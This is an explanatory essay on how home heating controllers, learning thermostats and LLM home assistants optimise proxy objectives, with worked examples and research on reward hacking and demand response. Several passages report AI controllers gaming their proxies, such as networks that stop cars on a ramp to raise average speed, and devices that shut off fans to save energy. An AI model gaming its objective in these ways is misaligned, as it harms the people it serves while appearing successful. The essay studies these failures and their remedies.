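On the cold evening, the heat pump, car charger and computer compete for a shared 1.5 kW. On an ordinary evening, the house can buy more electricity, but most heating objectives also penalize energy use, so the device can still raise its score by turning other equipment off. Suppose heating beyond 6 units adds nothing to the device's comfort score, and each unit of energy used lowers the score slightly. The house has 4 units left for ventilation, but the device still turns the fans off because that saves energy and the objective gives ventilation no value.

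More warmth is better only up to a point, and a bedroom at 35 °C is too hot. If the objective has a comfort band and no energy term, taking energy from the fans does not advance the objective once the rooms are warm enough.

In a home, there is also a natural limit to how bad an outcome can get. The worst a computer can do is be off, though that can lose someone's unsaved letter. Designers can rule out more bad outcomes by setting hard limits. In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the controller only nudges the thermostat's set point up or down, and a hard limit keeps the result within a safe comfort range.

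Finally, a device can sacrifice only what it can affect. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that the choice of action variable determines where a learning controller connects to the equipment, and the algorithm does not. For example, a home energy manager that runs both the boiler and the fans can stop the fans, but a thermostat wired only to the boiler cannot.

### Remedies in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive three remedies. The first is to make the device leave unchanged every attribute that the objective doesn't mention. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, provided the objective values the mentioned attributes as the user does. In the house with 6 unspent units, the device would hold ventilation at 2 and raise heating to 8, for a utility of 4.24. In the house that starts at 2 and 8, it could do nothing, because all the energy is in use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell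 acknowledge that it is hard to keep a machine from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

The second remedy is for a person to review the objective regularly and update it to mention whatever matters most at that moment. When heating is at 2 and ventilation at 8, an extra unit of heating is worth about twice as much as an extra unit of ventilation, so the objective should mention heating. When both are at 5, an extra unit of either is worth the same, and the person should stop the device. This works only if the device changes little between reviews and never cuts ventilation by more than the extra heating requires. If it could cut more, it might give up nearly all the ventilation for a trivial gain in heat, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off at once.

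The third remedy combines the other two. At each review, the objective includes the attributes where an extra unit of the resource does the most and the least good, and the device holds everything else constant. Under further assumptions about the shape of U and C, the process converges to the best possible state.

Neth replies that people use a proxy because what they care about is hard to measure, yet these remedies assume they can measure it. He suggests a less demanding rule of stopping when things start getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving, but it doesn't guarantee the best outcome. It also depends on people noticing when things get worse. A family will notice a cold room within minutes, but may not notice that the air in a warm one is getting stale.

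### The cars that never merged

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found a sacrifice of this kind in a simulated road network, one that depended on how capable the controller was. They simulated a highway that cars join from a ramp. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the acceleration of a few others, based on their own position and speed and those of the cars just ahead and behind.

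Neural networks controlling cars on a highway ramp were meant to keep the average commute short, but they were trained to maximize average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed, because the highway traffic kept moving freely and greatly outnumbered the stopped cars. The average commute got much longer, because the people on the ramp never arrived.

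The average speed can rise even when one car stops. In a hypothetical example, 20 cars all drive at 20 metres per second while one of them merges, so their average speed is 20. If that car stops and the other 19 speed up to 22, the average rises to 20.9, although the stopped car never finishes its trip. The stopped car still counts in the average, but stopping takes only its own 20 metres per second off the total, while the other cars add 38.

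Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. As the networks grew, the proxy score tended to rise and the true score to fall, sometimes suddenly. Because of these sudden drops, which the researchers call phase transitions, good results from a small controller are weak evidence about a larger one. Increasing capability in other ways could also lower the true score. When the driving network could choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true score fell. In a video game, longer training improved both scores at first and then reduced the true one.

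The study tested nine faulty objectives across traffic, epidemic control, insulin dosing and the video game. Five led to worse true results, four of them with a phase transition, while the other four didn't worsen true results. In one version of the game, larger networks did better on both the faulty objective and the true one.

Traffic researchers still use proxies of this kind. *C²T* (2026) describes a common reward for traffic lights, based on the number of vehicles entering an intersection minus the number leaving, and notes that it covers only short-term efficiency. A car waiting on a side street adds one to the count whether it has waited ten seconds or ten minutes. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for moving traffic-light controllers out of simulation, allows for objectives with terms that the simulator cannot compute. One method it compares tries out several short-lived controllers,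 each trained on a single term, and uses their results to estimate how much each term counts in the real objective. Another tries a fixed set of weights for only the terms the simulator can compute.

### Why a good proxy stops working

Average speed was a reasonable choice because fast traffic and short commutes go together in ordinary driving. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this observation into a definition of *reward hacking*, the usual name for scoring well on a proxy but poorly on the real goal.

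One definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, which is a familiar way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true objective over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy does worse on the true objective than the base policy did. The correlation requirement excludes objectives that were never sensible, and the comparison with the base policy sets a clear threshold for failure.

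The correlation describes only familiar behaviour, but optimisation can produce unfamiliar behaviour. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic provides almost no evidence of how doing so affects commutes. Pan and colleagues instead measured the correlation over the behaviour of their own controllers, and it was negative for average speed in the merging task.

The same thing can happen in the house. Suppose the household has always used equal amounts of heating and ventilation, 3 units of each on mild days and 5 on cold ones. On all those days the user's utility is exactly twice √h, so the device's score correlates perfectly with it. When the device then maximises the score, it chooses 10 units of heating and no ventilation, which leaves the household worse off than on any day in the record.

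### Staying close to a trusted policy

The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty from the proxy score as the new policy moves away from the base policy. They prove that

gain in true objective ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations. χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies behave. It is calculated by dividing how often each situation-action pair occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the base policy, subtracting 1, and averaging the results over the new policy's behaviour.

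Suppose r is 0.8 and drivers stop on the ramp 1% of the time. If a new policy raises this to 2% and keeps all other behaviour in its usual proportions, χ² is about 0.01, and any proxy gain above 0.06 standard deviations guarantees a real improvement. If the policy raises it to 50%, χ² is about 24, and the proxy has to gain about 3 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees an improvement. The theorem doesn't cover behaviour that never occurs under the base policy, so it doesn't protect the household from the plan of 10 and 0.

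The researchers tested the penalty in simulations that included traffic, insulin dosing and epidemic control. The table gives the true score, where closer to zero is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Insulin dosing | Epidemic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy with the best penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 | −10.24 |
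| True objective | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

In traffic, where the true score was total commute time, training on the proxy alone made commutes 25 times worse than ordinary driving. With the penalty, they were half as long as in ordinary driving, close to the result of training on the true objective. The gain in epidemic control was much smaller. For each method, these results use the penalty strength that gave the best true score. A manufacturer could not choose the strength that way, because nobody has written down the household's utility. The better penalties worked over a fairly wide range of strengths, which makes this less of a problem.

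Penalising unfamiliar *actions* did not improve on the base policy in either insulin dosing or epidemic control. A policy can give slightly less insulin each time, so that every dose looks normal, and still take the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A heating controller could likewise turn the heating down a little each hour and leave the house cold by the end of the week. Penalising unfamiliar situations as well prevents this more reliably. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition but trains for the least favourable true objective that still has the required correlation with the proxy.

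*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a building controller that uses a version of this remedy. The controller chooses positions for the chilled-water valves in a hotel's air conditioning and learns each night from the building's records. Its training penalizes valve positions that differ from those the previous version would choose. In a replay of sixty days of data without the new safeguards, the learned policy drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from the existing controller's valve positions.

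That is a reason to want an anchor, but it doesn't show that this one protects comfort. The penalty applies to actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no general guarantee is possible for penalties of that kind. The previous version also learned in a simulator. Neither version has controlled the hotel, because both have worked only in shadow mode, where the system records their commands without carrying them out. Ali and colleagues therefore report no measured effect on comfort or energy.

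A reference policy can also serve only as a baseline for scoring. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* calculates the controller's reward relative to a thermostat with a fixed set point. This makes scores comparable across buildings, but it does not keep the controller's behaviour close to the thermostat's.

### Whether household devices are too weak

A heat pump controller is far simpler than a large neural network, and Pan and colleagues found that cars controlled by their small networks merged properly. This might suggest that household devices cannot exploit a bad objective.

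But how much ability a device needs depends on how many options it has to compare. A home scheduler with three appliances and 48 possible start times for each has 110,592 combinations, and a cheap processor can check them all. The scheduler will find the best-scoring schedule even if that schedule is terrible for the household. The controller that cut off the computer on the cold evening had only two sensible plans to compare.

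Many bad solutions are also simple. Ali and colleagues gave their controller no reward for using less energy than its target, because it could otherwise have earned reward by keeping a valve closed while comfort collapsed. However, their comfort penalty stops growing once a room is 2 °C from its target, which creates the same problem as a threshold penalty. In one set of simulated runs, the room was more than 2 °C from its target for between 11% and 51% of the controller's steps. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives evidence from an even simpler setting, a cleaning task on a small grid. A basic learning program trained only on a proxy found two ways to exploit it without prompting. A penalty aimed at those two exploits removed them from the final policy, but the researchers had to know about the exploits before they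 could penalise them.

When the highest-scoring plan is also good for the user, a more capable optimiser is more likely to find it. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) describes a heat pump controller that pays about 1.3 euro cents each time the compressor starts, to account for wear. It can avoid this charge by never running the compressor or by running it continuously at varying power. The second way keeps the house warm. Whether a controller found it depended on the learning algorithm, and the one trained with soft actor-critic did.

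The objection is strongest for a fixed-rule thermostat, which does not search for anything, and weakens once a manufacturer gives a device more options. Suppose the heating in the first example could run only at 2, 5 or 8 units. The device would choose 8, and the user's utility would be 4.24. A software update then lets the device use any amount up to 10, without changing its objective. The device then chooses 10, which raises its score by 12% and lowers the user's utility by 25%.

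## Learning what a household wants from its actions and words

A manufacturer cannot foresee everything a household cares about, and households seldom write it down for the device. *When Smart Devices Are Stupid*, by He, Martinez and colleagues, reports a survey of 72 owners of smart devices, 59 of whom had never written an automation rule. Their most common reason was that they had no programming experience and thought learning would be a burden. A device can instead learn what people want from what they do, such as turning a dial, or from what they say to it. Both give only partial evidence of the user's utility, so the device can learn the wrong objective even if nobody chose a wrong weight.

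### The Adaptive House

In the 1990s the computer scientist Michael Mozer filled a former schoolhouse near Boulder, Colorado, with sensors and nearly five miles of wire, so that the house would "essentially program itself". It later became known as the Adaptive House. *The Neural Network House* (Mozer, 1998) describes its control program, ACHE (adaptive control of home environments). ACHE recorded temperature, light, sound and motion in every room, and it could operate 22 banks of lights, six ceiling fans, a water heater, a gas furnace and two electric heaters.

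ACHE looked for the way of running the house with the lowest long-run average of

d(x) + e(u)

- x is the state of the house at a given moment, and d(x) is the cost of the discomfort it causes.
- u is what ACHE decides to do at that moment, and e(u) is the cost of the gas or electricity this uses.

Both costs are in dollars, and a "misery-to-dollars" factor determines how heavily discomfort counts. Mozer explored two ways to set this factor from residents' behaviour. One estimated how much less work they got done when ACHE ignored their wishes, and the other adjusted the factor over several months according to what they were willing to pay for energy.

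When a resident changed a setting by hand, ACHE treated the override as evidence of discomfort and a sign that it had failed to meet a need. It did not simply copy the new setting, because a system trained to reproduce the temperatures people choose doesn't account for what those temperatures cost.

For example, suppose ACHE's lighting controller counts an override as 5 cents of discomfort, and an evening of light costs 0.2 cents at low brightness and 0.4 cents at medium. On the first evening ACHE leaves the lamp off because it initially assumes the resident has no preference. She turns it on, so ACHE now assigns "off" a cost of 5 cents. On the second evening ACHE tries low brightness, and she turns it up. On the third it tries medium, and she leaves it there. Mozer writes that training took only three or four attempts.

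ACHE also tested whether people would accept less light by sometimes choosing a dimmer light than the one it had settled on. If nobody objected, it lowered its estimate of the discomfort the dimmer light caused. After enough evenings without an objection, the dimmer light became the normal one.

Mozer describes the lighting controller through a sample scenario and gives no figures for residents' satisfaction or energy savings. He had tested the heating controller only in simulation, using real records of when people were home. In those simulations, it had a lower total cost than three other ways of running the heating, across a range of prices assigned to discomfort.

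### Silence as consent

A heating device could also learn from overrides how much the family with the newborn values an hour of heating. As before, skipping an hour saves 2 kWh and reduces the family's comfort by 1.5 degree-hours. Suppose the device skips an hour on each of three nights and records whether the family overrides it.

| Price per kWh | Saving from skipping the hour | Family's response | Implied price of a degree-hour |
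|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $1.00 | turn the heating back on | above $0.67 |
| $1.00 | $2.00 | turn the heating back on | above $1.33 |
| $2.50 | $5.00 | leave it off | below $3.33 |

The device can now place the price between $1.33 and $3.33. That range contains the family's true figure of $3.00 and excludes the $0.60 the manufacturer assumed.

This works only if the family knows the price of electricity that night and can override the device without effort. Suppose the thermostat is downstairs, and they would pay $3.00 to avoid getting up. A warm hour is worth $4.50 to them. At $0.50 per kWh it costs $1.00, so they gain $3.50 and get up. At $1.00 per kWh the gain is only $2.50, so they stay in bed, cold. The device records no override at the higher price and estimates that a degree-hour is worth between $0.67 and $1.33, less than half the true figure.

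People sometimes leave a thermostat alone even when they are uncomfortable. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed a woman who had worn a sweatshirt indoors, even in summer, because her old thermostat was too confusing to adjust. A program that learned from adjustments to that thermostat would have had no evidence that she was cold.

A resident's silence can also mean that she tolerated a mistake. In *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants* (Chiang, Chou and colleagues, 2020), 20 people acted out scenes in a laboratory living room while researchers secretly operated the appliances, sometimes the wrong ones. Participants generally didn't consider a wrong action inappropriate if it seemed reasonable or possibly useful, though most wanted the system to ask first when its confidence was low. If a resident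 says nothing when the system turns on a fan, her silence therefore doesn't show whether she wanted it on or just didn't mind.

### A guest's preference becomes a routine

The Nest, released in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It took about a week to build a heating and cooling schedule from the changes people made, and then kept revising it. Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had installed one, and ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. Most participants liked the Nest overall, largely because it was much easier to use than their old thermostats, but they disagreed about how well it learned. Nine people, many of whom kept regular hours, said it remembered their settings well enough, while eight said the learning did not work well.

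One man in the second group was content with his Nest in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay, and he had turned the temperature down for her. "Once you turn it down, then it learns that," he told the researchers. He could not find a way to train it to make different assumptions.

A single adjustment can have many explanations, so a careful learner would wait for it to happen again. Suppose one adjustment in ten reflects a lasting wish. Someone with a lasting wish repeats the adjustment at the same hour the next day with probability 0.9, and someone with a passing reason does so with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the wish is lasting rises from 10% to 33% after one repetition, 69% after two and 91% after three.

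If a guest who stays a week wants the room cool, her host may turn the thermostat down every day, just as someone whose own taste had changed would. The repetition doesn't help distinguish the two cases until she leaves. Adapting too early also removes evidence. If the thermostat lowers the temperature by itself on the second day, nobody needs to touch the dial, so it can't record whether the host would have kept adjusting it.

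Other owners described thermostats that found routines where none existed. In the survey by He and colleagues, one man wrote that his friend's family often fiddled with the dial, and the thermostat kept changing the temperature to follow a pattern that the friend said wasn't there. Another owner thought her household's schedules were too "crazy" for the Nest to adapt to. The researchers recruited participants in July 2018 through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Anyone with no bad experience of their own could report a friend's or describe one they expected, so the survey is good evidence that these problems occur, but it can't show how common they are.

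Yang and Newman suggest letting people flag an adjustment as an exception, so that the system doesn't learn from it. They expect this to be easy to program but hard to design well, because people may not know at the time that they are doing something exceptional. A paper by He and colleagues suggests using other sensors to work out when a visitor has gone, for instance from a fall in the number of phones on the home network. That would have helped the man whose daughter was visiting, but not someone who had turned up the heat because she had flu.

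### Stillness as absence

The Nest also had a motion sensor. If the sensor detected no movement for about two hours, the thermostat treated the house as empty and let the temperature drift to a level the user had set for absences. The sensor was in the thermostat, so it covered only the part of the house nearby.

One participant, a software developer in Arizona who lived alone, was working at home when he noticed the room getting warm. The thermostat had wrongly registered him as away, and the temperature had reached about 80 °F (27 °C). He set it back to 73 °F and switched the feature off. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house, but he left the feature off because he no longer trusted it. In four of the ten households that kept diaries, the sensor made the opposite error, failing to detect that people had left, and the system kept cooling or heating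 an empty home.

Shortening the two hours to one would detect more real absences, but it would also mistake more people sitting still for absent. ACHE had a better rule because it had a motion detector in every room. In Mozer's summary, a room counts as occupied, even without motion, until something moves in a neighbouring room that had been empty. Someone reading on the sofa for three hours still counts as present, because she could not have left without passing a sensor.

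Taken literally, the rule can fail when two people are home. If one leaves the living room for the kitchen while the other is asleep on the sofa, the movement in the kitchen marks the living room as empty.

### Two people and one thermostat

A thermostat usually cannot identify who turned the dial. It learns the most from whoever turns it most often, and applies what it learns to the whole household.

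Yang and Newman found one man who deliberately kept the thermostat from learning from his family. He thought the others set the temperature needlessly high or low and forgot to change it when they went out, so he wrote the schedule himself. It is unclear from the study whether his family agreed, because in 15 of the 19 households the researchers spoke only to the person in charge of the thermostat. That person was a man in 18 of the 19 households.

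Averaging what everyone wants can leave everyone uncomfortable, even though it sounds fair. Suppose Ana is comfortable between 17 and 19 °C and Ben between 21 and 23 °C. The midpoints of their ranges are 18 and 22 °C, and the average of those is 20 °C, which is outside both ranges.

| Room | Ana's degrees outside her band | Ben's degrees outside his band | Total | Total of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
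| 18 °C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 19 °C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 °C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 °C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 22 °C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

If one person prefers 19 °C and another prefers 21 °C, a linear penalty gives the same total discomfort at 19, 20 and 21 °C. The average, 20 °C, leaves neither person comfortable, while 19 or 21 °C would suit one of them. If the penalty is the square of the difference, 20 °C scores best, because squaring makes a two-degree difference for one person worse than a one-degree difference for each. Choosing between the penalties is a judgement about fairness, so it cannot be settled by a record of dial turns.

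A learner might not arrive at 20 °C either. If Ben sets the dial to 22 °C three times for every time Ana sets it to 18 °C, the average of their adjustments is 21 °C. At that temperature Ben is comfortable and Ana is two degrees too warm, only because Ben is more willing to get up and change the dial.

The best temperature setting often changes over the day. If Ana is alone in the house for three hours every morning and Ben for three hours every evening, holding the house at 20 °C causes six degree-hours of discomfort a day. Keeping it at 19 °C in the morning and 21 °C in the evening causes none, provided the house can warm up in between.

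Some couples disagree about something they can't express by setting a temperature. A woman in the survey by He and colleagues wrote that her husband wanted the house "like a fridge" and that she wanted to be able to pay for the electricity. To keep the bill within their budget, she constantly changed what their Nest had learned. Her concern was money, but a thermostat that learns only from temperatures can't distinguish her from someone who enjoys a warm house. The researchers propose that such devices should detect conflicts between family members and guide them towards a fair resolution, but they don't say what would be fair.

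### Residents who adapt to the device

As people find out how a learning device behaves, some of them change their habits to suit it. The Arizona developer walked past his thermostat once an hour for the rest of that day to make sure it registered him, although he had already turned the feature off. Another participant played with his Nest throughout the first week and found that the schedule it had learned was "all over the map". He erased everything and from then on adjusted the thermostat no more than three times a day. Months later he deleted the one-off changes it had stored. It then seemed to stop learning, and he thought this was probably his own fault.

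In the laboratory study by Chiang and colleagues, participants named four kinds of strategy for making a home's predictions more accurate, including "simplifying" and "complying". These strategies make it harder to tell whether a device has learned well. When residents give up irregular habits because the device can't handle them, its predictions improve and it records fewer overrides, both of which look like success to the manufacturer.

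Yang and Newman report that Mozer, who lived in the Adaptive House, came to think that such systems must educate their residents so that people can act sensibly when something fails. The first Nest did not explain what it had learned. Many participants also could not tell whether it had saved them any energy, and one joked that playing with it might have cost him an extra 300 dollars.

### From a sentence to device commands

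A spoken request can include things that a dial cannot. The woman with the cold husband could have said that she cared about the bill. Her words would still need interpretation, and how much depends on how fully they specify the action. King, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Thoughtful Things*, distinguish three levels:

- A well-specified command names the setting and its value, such as "set to 50% brightness".
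- A moderately underspecified command only alludes to them, such as "make it dimmer".
- A fully underspecified command mentions neither, such as "it's too bright".

Earlier voice assistants such as Alexa and Google Home handled loosely worded commands poorly. They matched each sentence to one of a fixed set of actions, so people had to phrase requests in rigid ways.

Suppose somebody in the example household says, "Make it comfortable but keep the bill down." This is fully underspecified and contains two goals. An assistant built on a language model has to get from that sentence to commands for the heat pump and the car charger:

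1. It collects the context, which may include the list of rooms and devices, their current settings, the time and any stored notes about the person speaking.
2. It settles on a reading. "Comfortable" might mean 20 °C in the living room until bedtime. "Keep the bill down" might mean charging the car later, or it might mean accepting 18 °C.
3. It decides whether that reading is safe to act on or whether to ask a question first.
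4. It translates the reading into commands that the devices accept, for instance a target of 20 °C for the heat pump and a start time of half past midnight for the charger.
5. It sends the commands and checks that the devices have carried them out.

The sentence gives no price for a degree-hour, and it fits $0.60 as well as $3.00. The assistant has to supply the missing price, and it may do so without stating a number the family could correct.

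In the prototypes built by King and colleagues, that weight comes from a larger language model. They made a lamp and a thermostat that each run a small model on a cheap computer. To train the small models, they generated random device settings and had the larger model write a request that would lead to each one. If someone asks the lamp to "make it more welcoming in here", the result reflects the larger model's idea of a welcoming room. The resident may share that idea, but the training used no information about her.

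### How SMH-Bench tests home assistants

*SMH-Bench* (June 2026), by researchers from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, tests language models in simulated homes, which range from small flats to one with 31 rooms and 135 devices. It has 1,100 tasks, 50 in each of 22 types. GPT-5 wrote the tasks from the state of each home, the simulator checked them for consistency, and people reviewed those that passed.

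For tasks that change something, the simulator carries out the model's commands, rejects any that are invalid and compares the final state of the home with the target. Devices that the request didn't concern must be unchanged, so a model that dims the right lamp fails if it also turns off a fan. For tasks that set up a rule, both the trigger and the resulting action must be correct. GPT-5 judged answers and clarifying questions, and agreed with human reviewers on 98% of a random sample of 200.

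The researchers tested 13 models in two modes. In the one-shot mode, the model received a full description of the home and had to reply at once. In the interactive mode, it started with only a list of rooms and devices, looked up the rest and saw the result of each command. The table gives success rates in percent, with medians calculated from the 13 published scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average in both modes.

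| Task | Median, one-shot | Median, interactive | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-shot | Gemini 3.1 Pro, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | 81.3 | 88.0 | 95.3 | 94.0 |
| Several devices or conditions | 66.0 | 68.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Ambiguous request | 61.3 | 84.7 | 72.7 | 92.0 |
| Rule for later | 52.0 | 48.7 | 70.7 | 64.0 |
| Follow-up in a conversation | 79.0 | 80.0 | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| Remembered preference | 71.0 | 73.0 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
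| Question about the home | 84.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 | 88.0 |

Ambiguity was a serious problem mainly when the model had only one chance to reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 61.3% to 91.3% once it could look things up and react to what it found. With only one reply, the models also tended to make different errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted when it should have asked 46 times and asked when it should have acted 14 times, while GPT-5.4 made the first error 25 times and the second 60 times. In a house, acting without asking surprises people, and they stop using an assistant that asks too often.

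The test's correct answers are partly a matter of judgment. For "I am going to rest for a while", the example target is a device playing light music, which many people would not want while resting.

Scores on remembered preferences ranged from 27% for MiniMax-M2.7 to 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the interactive mode. In one of these tasks, the user says only "Time to sleep", and the model has to use a stored note of what she means by this to put a particular device in sleep mode, turn off its light, and set its humidity target to 50%. Turning off reasoning before replying in DeepSeek-V3.2 lowered its one-shot scores on remembered preferences by 30 to 35 percentage points, depending on the size of the home.

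Most models did worst at setting rules for later, and the typical model got about half of them right. This matters for energy because "keep the bill down" usually calls for a rule such as "charge the car after midnight, unless it is nearly empty". Scores were also lower in larger homes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average in the interactive mode fell from 90.2% in the simple homes to 78.6% in the complex one, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score on requests that involved several devices or conditions fell from 80.8% to 14.0%. The example household, with three devices to manage, is at the easy end of this range. Newer models would probably score higher throughout.

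### Misunderstanding a request and failing to carry it out

An assistant may understand what a user wants and still fail to do it. *SMH-Bench* describes a model that was asked to heat water in a particular bathroom. It found the right heater and command but left out the water temperature and quantity, so the simulator rejected the command. In another task, the user wanted stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness when a sensor detected someone. The model identified the kind of trigger, inspected the sensors and asked for confirmation about some of them, but never created the rule. In a third, the user wanted a reception room to feel welcoming, with suitable lights, temperature and music. The model spent six of its ten permitted steps inspecting individual lamps and ran out of steps after adjusting one.

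Faulty commands of the first kind made up nearly half of the errors recorded for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the interactive mode, but only about 7% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4's most common error was a required change missing from the final state, which could happen because the model either misread or failed to act.

If the assistant has understood the request but sent an invalid command, an engineer can fix the failure by making it check each command against the list of values the device needs. That check won't help if the assistant has misread the request, which is the only one of these failures that is an objective mismatch. For example, if it takes "keep the bill down" to mean "let the bedroom fall to 16 °C", the family will be cold even if every command is valid.

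Other benchmarks are narrower. *SMH-Bench* compares itself with HomeBench (2025), which has about 170,000 items testing whether models carry out valid instructions and recognise invalid ones, for one device or several. It also describes SimuHome (2026), which has 600 tasks in a simulator where time passes, and covers rules that take effect later and requests that need clarification. According to *SMH-Bench*, neither tests remembered preferences. *Trust Your Memory* (2026) focuses on them, arguing that earlier systems stored facts about their users but treated them only as background.

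None of the 22 task types in SMH-Bench involves residents who disagree or requires a model to weigh comfort against the energy bill. The memory tasks also give the model a true statement of the user's preference. In a real home, a system has to infer that preference first, and if it learns from changes to the thermostat dial, it can make the same mistakes as the Nest. If an assistant had stored "the user likes the house cool every day" after the pregnant daughter's visit, it could have followed that note perfectly and still kept the house cooler than her father wanted.

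## Heating and cooling adjusted to relieve the grid

Even if a thermostat has learned exactly what a household likes, someone outside the house may have permission to change the temperature. In demand response, electricity companies usually pay for that permission.

*Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, explains that supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the shortage can raise prices sharply, damage equipment and cause long power outages over large areas. To protect the rest of the grid in an emergency, a utility may impose rolling blackouts, which cut power to one district after another for short periods. Turning down thousands of heat pumps or air conditioners by a degree or two is a milder way to reduce demand.

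### From enrolment to rebound

Households enrol first, often months before the utility adjusts their thermostats. Seattle City Light's *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ* describes one such programme, which covers electric heating as well as cooling. A household gets $50 for joining and $20 for each season it takes part. In return, the utility may change the thermostat's setting by up to 3 °F (1.7 °C) for one to three hours, up to 15 times a season. The electricity account holder agrees for the whole household. Joining can be as simple as following a prompt from the thermostat's manufacturer, and the FAQ includes an entry for people who are unsure how they signed up.

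The utility calls an event when it expects a peak in demand or a power station fails. It seldom contacts the thermostats itself. Google's *One click away* (2024) describes companies that work as "switchboards" between utilities and device makers. These companies, called aggregators, control many customers' devices together and sell the combined reduction in demand. The utility gives the aggregator a start and end time, and the aggregator has the new settings sent to the enrolled thermostats over the internet.

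Many programmes first heat or cool the house beyond its usual setting. In Seattle this can last an hour, and a resident who cancels the pre-heating also leaves the event. The programme then changes the thermostat setting. In the FAQ's winter example, on a 23 °F (−5 °C) day, the setting drops from 71 to 69 °F at 5 p.m. and returns to 71 °F at 8 p.m.

Xcel Energy's *AC Rewards Program Terms for Minnesota Residential Customers* describes both this method, a temperature offset, and duty cycling, in which the thermostat might repeatedly switch the air conditioner off for 15 minutes and then let it run for 15. With an offset, cooling resumes once the room reaches the new setting, so the occupants know roughly how warm it will get if their equipment can keep up. On the 15-minute duty cycle, the air conditioner can run only half the time, however hot the house becomes.

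In most programmes, a resident who dislikes the change can move the setting back. Under the Minnesota terms, which Xcel filed with a regulator in 2019, events that allow this are called voluntary, but Xcel can also order mandatory events, which nobody can opt out of. It may do so only after the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid has declared a Level 2 alert, meaning that a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected needs.

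After the event, the house has to return to its usual temperature. Suppose the example household's 2 kW heat pump needs to run half the time to hold 20 °C on a mild winter evening. The house cools by 1 °C an hour with the heat pump off and warms by 1 °C an hour with it running continuously. From 5 to 8 p.m., the utility lowers the set point by 2 °C. The table gives the heat pump's electricity use in kilowatt-hours.

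| Hour | No event | Event | Event with pre-heating to 21 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 p.m. | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5–6 p.m. | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–7 p.m. | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7–8 p.m. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8–9 p.m. | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 9–10 p.m. | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Without pre-heating, the house falls to 18 °C at 7 p.m. and the heat pump has to restart before the event ends. Pre-heating keeps the heat pump off for all three hours. It also reduces the occupants' discomfort from 6 degree-hours below 20 °C to 4.

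The total stays at 6 kWh in every column. A real house would save a little, because it loses less heat while it is cool, but Seattle City Light tells customers they are unlikely to see a lower bill. The electricity use has mostly moved to a later hour. From 8 to 10 p.m. the heat pump draws twice its usual power, an effect called rebound. If 100,000 such homes returned to normal at 8 p.m., together they would draw 100 MW more than usual, which could create a new peak.

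### What the utility and the aggregator want

A utility may call an event simply because power is expensive. The Spokesman-Review's *Why more Washington state utilities want to remotely control your thermostat* describes a cold snap in January 2024, when wholesale prices in the Pacific Northwest rose to around $1,000 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times the normal level. Seattle City Light aims to cut its peak demand by about 50 megawatts, which at that price could save about $50,000 an hour before it pays any incentives.

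In the example with pre-heating, the utility moves 3 kWh out of the expensive hours. If electricity costs it $1.00 per kWh during the event and $0.10 at other times, it saves $2.70. A household that values a degree-hour at $0.60 loses $2.40 worth of comfort, which leaves a gain of $0.30 to share. The family with the newborn values a degree-hour at $3.00 and loses $12, more than the utility saves. Both homes receive the same command, so the family can stay out of the event only by refusing to enrol or by overriding the command.

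The aggregator and the utility also need a reduction in demand they can count on. O'Connor writes that federal law requires demand response to be quantifiable and reliable, and that since 2008 the federal regulator has required demand response and power stations to be treated similarly. If enough people override an event, the utility has to find the missing power elsewhere when the grid is already strained. South Dakota's regulator asked Xcel Energy why a customer who could opt out should get a rebate at all. In *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019), Xcel answered that it would track opt-outs, and that it could change the terms of customers who abused the option or remove them from the programme.

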